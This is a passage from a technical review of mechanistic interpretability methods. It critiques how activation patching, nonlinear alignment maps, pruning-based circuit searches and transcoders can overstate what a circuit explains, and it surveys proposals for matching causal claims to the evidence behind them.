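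Divergence can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues add to the network a class C whose score rises with a context value. After the patch through $u_3$, the network chooses class A when the context value is below 0.75 and class C when it is above. Without a patch, class C can't win unless the value exceeds 1.25. A researcher who tested only low context values would think that the patch had only changed the network's choice from B to A.

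Whether this is harmful depends on what researchers claim. Grant and colleagues distinguish claiming to have found "a computational pathway that does X" from claiming to have found "the computational pathway that does X". Activating $u_3$ is good evidence that the network contains a route to class A, but no evidence that class A inputs normally take it. The same distinction applies to most of the dispute over the MLP direction in GPT-2 small, where patching reveals a possible route for name order but not the one the model uses.

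### Training patches to stay closer to natural activations

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce divergence by adding a term called the counterfactual latent loss to the DAS training objective. For each patch, they average natural activations that have the variable values the patch should produce. The loss penalises the patched activation's distance from that average and any difference in direction between the two.

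In the Boundless DAS experiment, a small weight on this loss reduced the earth mover's distance and preserved patching accuracy. The original dataset contained few natural examples with the right combination of values, so each patch needed a newly generated one. Generating these examples may be difficult for less tidy tasks.

They also tested a modified loss on artificial activations with ten classes and two known features. Training on the usual objective left a distance of 0.032 along those features, while training on the new loss alone left 0.007. Accuracy was above 99 per cent with both, so it barely reflected the difference in divergence.

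The benefit appeared when training and testing used different groups of classes. Across 30 training runs, accuracy on the new classes was about 3.4 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in distance, and distance accounted for 73 per cent of the variation. The runs came from only five random seeds, two groups of classes and three training objectives, so they aren't 30 independent pieces of evidence.

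The loss reduces both harmless and harmful divergence. They acknowledge that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that the patch avoids hidden pathways, and that they have no general method for telling which divergence is harmful.

### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

DAS normally looks for information along linear directions. Some features may not be stored that way, so a researcher might let it learn a nonlinear map instead. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without limits on the map, a perfect match between the model and a proposed algorithm no longer distinguishes that algorithm from others.

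In their setting, an alignment map converts a layer's activation into new coordinates, some of which stand for a variable in the proposed algorithm. The researcher swaps those coordinates between two inputs and converts the result back into an activation. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The definition requires the map to be reversible but not linear.

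The proof assumes that the network and the algorithm give the same outputs on the inputs in question. It also assumes input-injectivity (different inputs produce different activations) and output-surjectivity (the layer's activations can lead to every possible output). Sutter and colleagues consider such assumptions reasonable for real networks.

These assumptions let an unrestricted map work like a lookup table. Since every input has its own activation, the map can assign each activation the value that the algorithm's variable would have for that input. After a swap, it can send the new combination of values to an activation that yields the predicted answer, since one exists for every answer. That activation may be one that no input produces. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

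Suppose someone claims that a network given two numbers first checks whether they are equal. Even if the network never does this, its activations are still different for each pair of numbers. A flexible enough map can therefore label each activation "equal" or "unequal" and, whenever a label is swapped, convert the new label into an activation that produces the right output.

The experiments show that this can happen with maps that researchers can train in practice. Sutter and colleagues reached 100 per cent interchange-intervention accuracy on name completion with randomly initialised Pythia language models, which have learned nothing about names or language. They could also align the smallest trained Pythia models with an algorithm for the task, even though these models can't do the task. In randomly initialised versions of the small networks from the original DAS experiments, accuracy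 exceeded 80 per cent.

In the original experiments, the first layer of a network was easier to align with the proposed algorithms than later layers were, which might suggest where the computation takes place. This difference disappeared with more flexible maps.

High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the algorithm explains how the network processes an ordinary prompt, though it is often read that way. Wu and colleagues state that an algorithm with 100 per cent accuracy faithfully explains how the network behaves under the interventions performed. That can be true even of a random network, because the map defines the interventions.

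Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the result, but it assumes that the network stores the relevant information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some networks don't. Without the restriction, they see no principled way to trade off a map's complexity against its accuracy. Linearity isn't a complete safeguard, since the direction that worked in an MLP layer with random weights was linear.

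A random network is a useful control here. If the same kind of map, trained the same way, is equally accurate on a random network, its accuracy is not evidence that the model learned the proposed algorithm during training. The complexity of the map may still be informative even when accuracy is not, since the maps needed for perfect accuracy on name completion became simpler as the Pythia models trained.

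## Small circuits found by searching against an ablation

A flexible enough map can match a random network to almost any algorithm. A search for a small circuit is similarly flexible because it selects which parts of the network to delete based on the resulting score. The circuit may then perform well only because of those deletions. In 2026 this became a concrete concern for circuits small enough for a person to read in full.

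### Pruning a transformer made mostly of zeros

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has only a few connections, and a person can trace its inputs and outputs.

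The models were trained on Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, and searched for the smallest set of nodes that could perform each task. A node is just one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one number that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream.

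The search gives every node a switch. A node that is off outputs its average over the training data at every token of every prompt. Gradient descent adjusts the switches to reduce both the loss on the task and the number of nodes that stay on. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which a model would get by always giving the right answer a probability of 86 per cent.

Circuits from sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

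Gao and colleagues call their circuits sufficient because each still does its task when every other node is mean-ablated, and necessary because ablating only the circuit severely harms the model. They concede that mean ablation is a weaker test than causal scrubbing, which would replace a deleted activation with any value it takes on real text. In early experiments, even that part of causal scrubbing was much harder for their circuits to pass. They defend mean ablation by arguing that pushing a network off-distribution should hurt performance much more often than it helps, so the method is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is.

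This argument is reasonable for an ablation chosen in advance, but much weaker for a search, which tries a huge number of ablations and keeps one that helps, even if very few do.

Some of their evidence doesn't depend on pruning. For a task about closing nested lists, they worked out that the model averages a signal from opening brackets over all the tokens so far. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so they predicted that the model would make mistakes on long enough nested lists. The full, unpruned model did, and its errors followed the strength of the averaged signal. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so long lists may be hard for other reasons too. Still, this tested a prediction about the whole model that could easily have failed, which scoring a pruned circuit does not do.

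### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. He reproduced the main result on two of his three tasks, where all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits.

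Drori then checked whether the circuits describe what the models do. One of his tasks uses prompts like "when leo ran to the beach," which should continue with "he", or with "she" if the name is Mia. He changed the task so that the correct answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

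The difference in size is somewhat reassuring, as Drori says, but it would be hard to use in practice because nobody knows in advance how many nodes the real mechanism for a new task should need. A simpler check is to run the full model on the nonsense task, which would show that the model doesn't do the task. That check doesn't help with a real task, where the full model and the circuit both give the right answer whether or not they compute it the same way.

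On the real tasks, Drori therefore compared the internals of the pruned model with those of the original. The pronoun circuit uses one attention head, which attends strongly to the name in the original model but equally to every token in the pruned model. The pruned head can still pick up the name because the remaining nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. The circuit therefore leaves out how the model finds the name, an important part of the original computation.

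Some nodes also changed their role. In the pruned model for telling questions from statements, one node is negative on questions and close to zero elsewhere, and it helps determine the punctuation. In the original model, the same node's activation at the end of a sentence doesn't predict whether the sentence is a question. Another node tracks the gender of the first name only after pruning. A third node changed less. It is positive for male names in the original model and negative for female names in the pruned model, so its value is higher for male names in both.

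Drori's last test used a simplified version of the name-completion task, with prompts like "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her". The pronoun refers to the first person. He pruned only on prompts that name one man and one woman, and on those prompts two rules give the right answer:

- use the gender of the first name;
- use the opposite of the second name's gender.

Prompts with two men or two women separate the rule about the first name from the rule about the second, because the second rule always gives the wrong pronoun on them. The full model was right on 89 per cent of mixed prompts and 81 per cent of same-gender prompts, so it must mostly follow the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts and kept the 77 runs that reached a loss below 0.15. Their results on same-gender prompts have a large spike at zero, which means that many of the circuits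 implemented only the rule about the second name.

The full model does slightly worse on same-gender prompts, which would make sense if the second name had a small influence on its answers. If so, the wrong rule already had a minor influence in the full model, and pruning made it the whole mechanism.

These experiments don't directly refute Gao and colleagues' published circuits. Drori's models were smaller, his tasks involved natural language, and he used zero ablation because it usually gave much smaller circuits. He later thought that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though they would have needed around 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. He limits his conclusion to the pruning algorithm and leaves open whether training with sparse weights is promising.

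One commenter was surprised by this and wrote that "in our experiments we generally found the opposite", with smaller circuits under mean ablation. The same commenter found the evidence that nodes change their behaviour "very crisp". If the ablation that gives the smallest circuits varies between settings, researchers can't avoid the problem just by switching to mean ablation.

Before Drori's post, *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) had already argued that zero and mean ablation shift the network off-distribution, so pruning may learn a new solution instead of finding the one the model uses. Drori cites earlier work that got good performance on image tasks just by choosing which parts of a network with random weights to keep. One commenter asked whether this was merely the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that random networks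 contain small subnetworks that can learn a task well. Someone replied that those subnetworks still have to be trained, whereas the masked random networks were not, and the commenter conceded.

### How deletion can create a behaviour

Suppose three nodes add +3, +4 and −4 to the score for an answer. Together they add 3. Ablating only the last node raises the total to 7, ablating only the middle one lowers it to −1, and ablating only the first lowers it to 0. Each additional node doubles the number of combinations of nodes to ablate, so 30 nodes give more than a billion. A search over many nodes can therefore come close to almost any target.

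Another commenter on Drori's post explained that the search can ablate nodes that matter to the computation but whose effects cancel out in just the way needed to produce the right answer. The commenter had seen similar results in their work on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler parts.

The same thing can happen when the answer has to depend on the input, as in the nonsense task. Suppose four nodes affect the choice between "is" and "when" as follows, with positive numbers favouring "is".

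| Nodes that contribute | Male name | Female name |
|---|---|---|
| P | +2 | −1 |
| Q | −2 | +1 |
| R | +1 | −2 |
| S | −1 | +2 |
| All four | 0 | 0 |
| P and R, with Q and S zeroed | +3 | −3 |

The whole network favours neither word. If the search zeroes Q and S, the network favours "is" after male names and "when" after female ones by 3 logits, or a probability of 95 per cent if these are the only two options. Each node carries some information about gender, and the network normally cancels that information's effect on these two words. To produce the preference, the search only has to remove half of what cancels that effect.

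Mean ablation wouldn't prevent this. If male and female names are equally common, Q averages −0.5 and S averages +0.5. These averages cancel, so the result is again +3 and −3. A test of necessity wouldn't expose the problem either. Ablating P and R but not Q and S gives −3 for male names and +3 for female names, so the network predicts the wrong word by a wide margin, and P and R look essential.

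Haider and colleagues recommend giving each deleted node its activation from a similar prompt with a different answer, because this pushes the network towards the wrong answer and makes the test harder. In the example, this would make things worse, because on a male name Q and S would take their values for a female name, +1 and +2, and the total would rise to +6. Their method would still reject the nonsense task, because it also penalises circuits whose predictions differ from the full model's. But such a penalty can't distinguish two rules that agree on all the prompts the search uses, such as the two rules about names.

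Comparing a circuit's full predictions with the model's can still reveal large differences that accuracy misses. On the name-completion task in GPT-2, Haider and colleagues also tested DiscoGP, an earlier search method that sets deleted connections to zero. Its circuit chose the right name on 93.1 per cent of prompts, close to the 95.2 per cent for a circuit from another method, Edge Pruning. But the KL divergence from the full model's predictions, which would be 0 for a perfect match, was 6.687 for DiscoGP and 0.169 for Edge Pruning. The logit difference was 8.75 for DiscoGP and 3.62 for Edge Pruning. Wang and colleagues had measured 3.56 for the whole model on their prompts, so the DiscoGP circuit probably prefers the right name far more strongly than GPT-2 does. These figures come from a paper that proposes a competing method, but the gap between the two circuits is very large.

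### Making a weak signal strong

Pruning can also exploit LayerNorm, the rescaling step that accounts for part of self-repair. Deleting most of a network greatly reduces the norm of the residual stream, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller factor and enlarges what is left.

Suppose ten nodes each add 1 in the direction of the right answer, and the residual stream has a length of 100. Dividing by the length gives a signal of 10/100, or 0.1. A circuit with only two of these nodes adds 2, but if the stream's length has fallen to 10, the signal is 2/10, or 0.2. After division, the circuit's signal for the right answer is twice the full model's, even though its nodes add only a fifth as much.

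Drori found that the residual stream was smaller in the pruned models. When he forced the pruned model to divide by the original model's factors, it needed much larger circuits to reach the same loss. He thinks researchers should do this, but it didn't reliably solve the problem. On same-gender prompts, it made the circuits behave more like the full model in the larger of two sparse models but less like it in the smaller one. He tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and reused them for all 100 runs, so one lucky or unlucky choice of settings might explain the difference.

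The original method includes another step that can strengthen a weak signal. Gao and colleagues found that their pruned models were often badly calibrated, so they rescaled and shifted the final logits to lower the loss. They say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. If a circuit's logit for the right answer is only 0.5 higher than its logit for the one wrong answer on every prompt, its loss is 0.47. Multiplying the logits by 4 lowers the loss to 0.13, which meets the target of 0.15.

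### Letting an adversary choose the ablation

The commenter who described the cancellation also proposed a remedy in which the researcher chooses which nodes to keep and an adversary ablates whichever subset of the others raises the loss most. The adversary can be another round of gradient optimisation. The commenter thinks this also removes the need to hold LayerNorm fixed.

In the example with "is" and "when", the researcher keeps P and R. The adversary can leave Q and S on, which brings the total back to 0 for every name, so the nonsense circuit does no better than guessing. The adversary can always leave everything on, so no circuit can pass on a task that the full model fails.

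The adversary needs a restriction, because if it can choose different ablations for each prompt, it can use noise to make a correct circuit fail. Suppose a circuit correctly adds 3 to the right answer's score, and 100 other nodes each add +0.1 or −0.1 at random on each prompt. With all 100 on, they usually change the total by only about 1. But the adversary can leave on only the 50 or so that are negative on that prompt, which adds −5 and turns 3 into −2. The commenter's group therefore makes the adversary choose one set of ablations for a whole batch of prompts. No fixed set of these nodes is consistently negative, so this attack stops working.

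Even with this restriction, the test is hard to pass. In the example of +3, +4 and −4, a circuit containing only the +3 gives the same answer as the whole network, but the adversary can ablate the +4 alone, which leaves −1. Whether that should count against the circuit depends on what the explanation is for. A researcher who only wants to know the net result can leave out two nodes that cancel, but one who wants to know how the network works should include them. Because of these extra nodes, circuits that pass the test will probably be larger and therefore harder to read. The commenter reports using the test for parameter decomposition, not for weight-sparse circuits.

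Researchers can also avoid the problem by not choosing nodes for their performance on a narrow task. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) follows up the OpenAI work by testing whether people can understand individual weights on the full training distribution. This approach needs no pruning search, but explanations of individual weights still have to be tested.

### Two circuits with almost nothing in common

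If a search can create circuits, not only find existing ones, it should be able to produce several for the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, showed that it can. They used DiscoGP to find a circuit for name completion in GPT-2, then ran the search again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. They set all deleted connections to zero and call a subnetwork that still works without them a sheaf. They define its accuracy as the share of prompts on which it ranks the right name above the other name.

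| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all connections | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of everything except the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of the connections found in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46, so the overlap is very small but roughly double what chance would produce. Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance.

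They went on to find 20 good circuits, and report that the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking while the set used by at least one kept growing, as must happen to some extent whenever more sets are added. More surprisingly, they found a circuit with only three connections, and the search could still find good circuits when they removed any one of the three. Three connections are far too few to contain the seven classes of heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues described by hand, so the small circuit must either do the task differently or leave out most of that mechanism.

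Chen and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't have a single mechanism for a task. They distinguish these mechanisms from backup heads, which mostly become active after an ablation, and argue that many mechanisms coexist when the model runs normally. They also argue on theoretical grounds that such circuits should be common, because the number of possible subnetworks grows combinatorially with model size.

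There is strong evidence that no search result should be called *the* circuit. The claim about normal operation has less support, and the last row of the table counts against it. With circuit A removed, the model still has 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 connections, but it does no better than guessing. If B were doing the task independently alongside A, the model should still be able to do it without A. B may depend on some of the 96 shared connections, or it may work only when the connections that normally interfere with it are set to zero, like P and R in the example above. The search also favors circuits whose removal disables the task, so the low accuracy without A is partly a result of how the circuit was chosen.

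### Different structure, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues interpret the 75 structurally different circuits from their copying task differently from how Chen and colleagues would. (Jingcheng Niu is an author of both papers.) The circuits came from three searches for each of five word-frequency conditions in each of five Pythia models. In every model except the smallest, the connections that appeared in most conditions alone recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. On this evidence, the searches had found one computation with different extra connections attached.

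A failure to find differences is informative only if the tests could have found them, so the tests were also run on a case with a known answer. This case used small transformers trained to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. The model had to copy a word from earlier in the prompt under one cue, and ignore the prompt and use a memorised pairing under the other. Direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components in six of the models, and in these six the tests detected differences in both structure and function.

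They got similar results for the copying circuits in a smaller experiment with subject–verb agreement. The tests would probably have missed accuracy advantages smaller than 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. The tests also compared connections between whole components, so they could have missed differences in computation at particular token positions or inside a component.

The two papers are compatible because their search methods differed. Bayat Makou and colleagues removed unneeded connections one at a time by activation patching, and nothing in that procedure steered the searches away from finding the same core. Chen and colleagues penalised overlap, which pushed the search away from any core, and set the rest of the network to zero, which gave it an opportunity to avoid one. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only the connections that appear in most of several searches.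 This is a sensible way to remove accidents of a single run, but it can't remove an artefact that the ablation produces in every run.

### Circuits that change with the data

A search can also return a different circuit without being designed to. Méloux and colleagues measured this for a family of fast methods that use gradients to estimate the effect of each connection. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks. For each, they made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed, and reran the whole search on each one.

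Pairs of circuits from these datasets had an average overlap of 0.561 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that overlap, two circuits of equal size share about 72 per cent of their connections. The circuits also gave a different output from the full model on 44 per cent of prompts. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average overlap of 0.799.

Changing the search settings had larger effects. On a task about choosing a later year, two settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections in the chat version of Llama, with only 3 connections in common. Both circuits gave different outputs from the full model on about a fifth of prompts, so neither was clearly the better account. On name completion, one setting gave a circuit of 9 connections, only one of which was in the 6-connection circuit the researchers used for comparison.

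The name-completion figures are weaker evidence about whether a good circuit is unique. The circuits compared all had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69 per cent of prompts, and two poor approximations can easily differ even if the model has a single mechanism. The circuits for choosing a year are better evidence because they work reasonably well and still have little in common.

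Méloux and colleagues distinguish between possible causes of instability. Several circuits could fit the data equally well, or the instability could come from small samples or errors in the fast estimates. Larger samples and better approximations could in principle reduce those errors, but several circuits could still fit equally well even with unlimited data. They recommend repeating the search on at least 100 resampled datasets and tentatively suggest a minimum average overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. High overlap would show that the method is consistent, but a search could achieve it by exploiting the same cancellation every time.

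### Explanations that skip a step

Drori hoped someone would run similar checks on attribution graphs, a popular way of tracing a model's computation on a single prompt. He expected the graphs to be more faithful than his circuits because their pruning method doesn't directly minimise task loss. However, researchers build many of these graphs from cross-layer transcoders, and training a transcoder is itself a search for a compact explanation.

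A transcoder uses a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once, to imitate a model's MLP layers. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), presented at ICML, tested this method on a small network that computes logical functions by a known mechanism. The transcoder matched the network's behaviour but replaced multi-step computations with sums of single-step ones. The usual penalties that keep few features active can encourage this replacement.

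It is easy to see why with a network that takes three inputs. Its first layer computes whether $a$ and $b$ are both true, and its second layer combines that result with $d$. A faithful transcoder has one feature for each step, so two features are active when all three inputs are true. An unfaithful one could also use two features:

- one for "$a$ and $b$ but not $d$", which supplies the first layer's output;
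- one for "$a$, $b$ and $d$", which supplies the outputs of both layers.

Only one feature is now active when all three inputs are true, so the penalty is lower. Both transcoders reproduce the output of each layer exactly. But in the unfaithful one, the second layer appears to compute the final answer straight from the inputs, without using the first layer's result.

An intervention on the original network could distinguish the two. If a researcher sets the first layer's result to "false" while $a$, $b$ and $d$ are all true, the network's final answer changes. The unfaithful graph implies that the answer should stay the same, because it has no path from that result to the answer.

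An earlier article on the Transformer Circuits Thread gives an even simpler example. A network can compute the absolute value of $x$ exactly with two neurons, as $\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$, but a transcoder that imitates the network can use a different mechanism.

The evidence from real language models is more limited. The ICML paper, which began as a one-week research sprint, reports that cross-layer transcoders and transcoders for individual layers sometimes give sharply different explanations of the same behaviour, and it calls this evidence preliminary. When the two disagree, at least one explanation is incomplete or wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which, because the language model's true mechanism isn't known.

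## Matching the strength of a claim to the intervention behind it

An ablation that ruins an answer, a patch that flips one, and a search that returns a small circuit all provide some evidence about how a model works. Overclaiming usually happens when researchers describe these results. Words such as "encodes", "uses" and "the circuit" imply more than any one of these experiments can show.

The table lists common claims, roughly from weakest to strongest. All but the last apply only to the inputs the researcher tested.

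| Claim | Experiment that supports it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| This intervention changes the output | Run the same inputs with and without it, and the outputs differ | The outputs match |
| The component carries information that varies across these inputs | Give it the activation it had on another of the inputs, and the output changes | Its activation is the same on all the inputs |
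| The component is necessary | Remove it from ordinary runs, and the behaviour breaks | The behaviour survives |
| The component is sufficient | Ablate everything else, and the behaviour survives | The behaviour breaks, although the ablation left in place everything the claim takes for granted |
| The effect is specific to the component | Matched random components have a much smaller effect, and other tasks suffer much less | Random components do as much, or other tasks suffer as much |
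| The model uses the component in normal operation | The component carries the signal on unmodified inputs, and swapping in its value from another real input changes the answer as predicted | The effect depends on an activation or a route that ordinary inputs don't produce |
| The component computes this function | Swap activations between many pairs of inputs, and the output follows the function even where rival functions predict something else | The output follows a rival function, or the component's inputs already contain the function's value |
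| The finding holds on other inputs | Repeat the experiment on a new kind of input chosen in advance | The effect disappears |

The order is only rough, because a component can fail the test in an early row and pass one in a later row. For example, when a researcher ablates the name movers in GPT-2 small, backup heads take over, so the name movers aren't strictly necessary even though the model normally uses them. The AND and OR networks also show that necessity and sufficiency don't imply each other.

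Many published results support only the claims in the upper part of the table. The name-completion circuit's 87 per cent score supports sufficiency only with the MLP layers intact and the other heads set to their averages. Removing Li and Subramani's circuits of heads and MLP layers caused damage that was hardly specific to one task. The direction that Makelov and colleagues trained in an MLP layer works through a pathway that the model hardly uses on ordinary prompts, and causal tracing with noise may have the same weakness. Some of the bracket hypotheses scored well even though they named a feature that only resembles the real one, and many of Drori's pruned circuits failed on a new kind of prompt.

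When an intervention removes little of a property, as some linear methods did in tests by Canby and colleagues, unchanged behaviour doesn't refute the claim that the model uses that property.

### What an ablation tests in causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues give a formal reason why an ablation can't support a claim about which function a component computes. In their theory, a researcher pairs the network with a much simpler causal model and maps the network's states and interventions to values and interventions in that model. The simple model is a faithful abstraction if each of these interventions on the network always has the outcome predicted by its counterpart in the simple model.

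For an ablation, the simple model needs only three variables: the input $X$, the output $Y$ and a switch $Z$. The switch is 0 when the component has the activation that the input would normally give it, and 1 otherwise. The output is

$$Y = \begin{cases} D(X) & \text{if } Z = 1 \text{ and the ablation should affect } X \\ N(X) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $N(X)$ is the network's normal output and $D(X)$ is the degraded output that the researcher predicts.

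Suppose someone ablates part of a captioning network to erase the concept of a dog. The simple model predicts bad captions for pictures of dogs and unchanged captions for everything else. If captions for cats also get worse, the simple model is wrong, so the test can detect damage to other captions, provided the researcher includes pictures of cats. But $Z$ records only whether the component is intact, and has no values that stand for "dog" or "cat". Geiger and colleagues conclude that ablation studies address whether a model uses a concept but don't characterise how.

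They describe circuit tests the same way, with $Z$ recording whether the connections outside the circuit are cut. The same three-variable model applies to causal scrubbing, where researchers use the detailed hypothesis only to choose which activations to swap.

An interchange intervention can test more. The researcher runs the network on a base input, replaces one component's activation with its activation on a source input, and compares the network's answer with the answer the proposed algorithm gives after the corresponding swap. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about two pairs of shapes, where the right answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm checks each pair and compares the two results. A researcher might hypothesize that one component of the network holds the result for the first pair.

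| Base input | Normal answer | First pair in the source | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| square, square; triangle, pentagon | false | triangle, pentagon | true |
| square, square; triangle, pentagon | false | pentagon, pentagon | false |
| square, triangle; triangle, pentagon | true | pentagon, pentagon | false |

The swaps let us predict which answers will change and which will stay the same, while an ablation would let us predict only that the answers get worse. A component that adds a constant could pass the ablation test, but it would fail the first and third swaps because its activation is the same in the source and the base.

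With three shapes, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 pairings of a base with a source, and 531,441 combinations when the results for the two pairs come from different sources. Geiger and colleagues hand-built a small network to follow the algorithm, and it gave the predicted answer every time.

A perfect score shows that the component carries enough information to determine whether the pair matches, but not that it does the comparing. If the component merely copied the first two shapes and a later layer compared them, swapping in another pair of shapes would also produce every predicted answer. To claim that the component does the comparing, a researcher must also show that the separate shapes go in and only the result comes out. And if the researcher may use any nonlinear map to locate that result, a perfect score means little, as Sutter and colleagues proved.

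### Pearl's three levels

Several proposals from 2026 would make researchers match their wording to their evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the three levels of causal question that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished. Their running example is a chat model that refuses some requests:

- Association: do certain activations predict whether the model will refuse?
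- Intervention: does changing those activations change how often it refuses?
- Counterfactual: on this particular prompt, where the model complied, would a certain change have made it refuse?

Evidence at one level doesn't support a claim at a higher one. A probe that predicts refusal shows that refusal can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses that information. A patch that changes the refusal rate doesn't show that the patched component is *the* refusal mechanism.

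Joshi and colleagues had a language model grade 186 claims from 50 papers, comparing the level of each claim's wording with the level of the method behind it. Of the 185 claims that received a valid score, 53.5 per cent could be read as claiming more than the method supports. Most of these described an intervention in words such as "encodes" or "the circuit", which the grading scheme treats as counterfactual. The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3 per cent) as elsewhere (52.9 per cent), so lack of space doesn't explain it.

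The figure measures how claims are worded more than whether they are wrong. The scheme grades "may encode" the same as "encodes", and a caveat later in a paper doesn't change the grade of a claim in its abstract. When Joshi and colleagues excused claims flagged only for a conventional verb or the word "the", the share fell to 47.0 per cent. Seven language models graded the claims with the same instructions and agreed only moderately on each claim's level, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on the same papers may also make the same mistakes.

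### Whether necessity is out of reach

Joshi and colleagues class necessity as a counterfactual claim and argue that ordinary ablation and patching can't establish it. To say that a component was necessary on prompt $x_0$ is, in their notation, to say that

$$y_{h \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0)$$

where $y(x_0)$ is the output that the model gave, and the left side is the output it would have given with the component's activation $h$ set to zero. Pearl's procedure for answering such a question starts from what happened and infers the background factors behind it. It then changes the variable of interest and works out the result with those background factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues say that patching makes the change but lacks the model needed for the rest.

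This is a real obstacle in medicine, because a patient who took a drug and recovered can't go through the same week again without it. But a researcher can run a network on the same input with and without an intervention. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats the input as the only background factor, because a given input and intervention always lead to the same output. If the model picks its words at random, the researcher can reuse the same random numbers. Two runs on the same prompt therefore give both sides of the inequality. This leaves nothing to infer in the inference step, and the network's own code is the causal model for the prediction step.

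So an ordinary ablation can show that a component was necessary on a tested prompt, and the argument for putting necessity on a separate level fails in this case. The argument does hold for some related claims. An average over prompts doesn't show that a component was necessary on each one, since a 50 per cent drop could mean complete failure on half the prompts and no effect on the rest. Reporting each prompt's result separately solves that problem. It is harder to support a claim about a concept, such as that a model would have answered differently "if it had not thought the speaker was honest", because someone has to know which activations amount to that thought, and rerunning the prompt can't identify them.

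"Without the component" is also ambiguous. Whether the component seems necessary can depend on the replacement value and on whether the researcher freezes later layers. Joshi and colleagues are right that a claim of necessity must specify what stays fixed. But researchers can do that by choosing which counterfactual to compute, and each choice takes one more run.

Their grading scheme is unclear about the same distinction. It puts ablation on the second level and "necessity tests" on the third, but a necessity test usually is an ablation, so the same experiment could get either grade depending on what the researchers called it. They recommend removing activations as well as restoring them, as a practical step towards showing necessity. They leave open the question of when patching gives true counterfactuals in transformers.

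The levels are most useful for catching claims that a model uses some information when the only evidence is a successful probe. They are much less useful for comparing interventions, because a zero ablation with no control and a carefully matched swap both belong to the second level. Joshi and colleagues separately use the term "identification gap" for evidence that is on the right level but fits several explanations. Most of the failures in the cases above are identification gaps, which the survey of 186 claims didn't measure.

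### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in the position paper *Position*, want researchers to state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which the data support a causal conclusion, as economists are expected to do. For example, an economist who claims that a training scheme raised wages may be assuming that the people who joined didn't differ from the others in some way that also affects wages. For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three assumptions: the chosen components account for every causal pathway, the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit, and the metric reflects the property that the claim is about.

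One proposal would require a paper's abstract to say whether it makes a causal claim and, if so, by what strategy. The main text would have a numbered section of assumptions, with reasons to believe each one. For each core assumption, the paper would give a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a finding that would count against it. The paper would also discuss how its conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

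One complaint is that papers report a good score where they should defend an assumption. For example, a large patching effect doesn't show that the effect goes through the pathway the model normally uses. Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a score as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, and three did so in part. Makelov and colleagues' study of misleading directions and Canby and colleagues' study of causal probing did separate the two, and both set out to expose failures of this kind.

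Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand, one person coded them all, and some of the codes are debatable. For example, the audit codes the study by Wang and colleagues as having no test that could have proved it wrong, but they tested whether their circuit was complete and reported that it partly failed.

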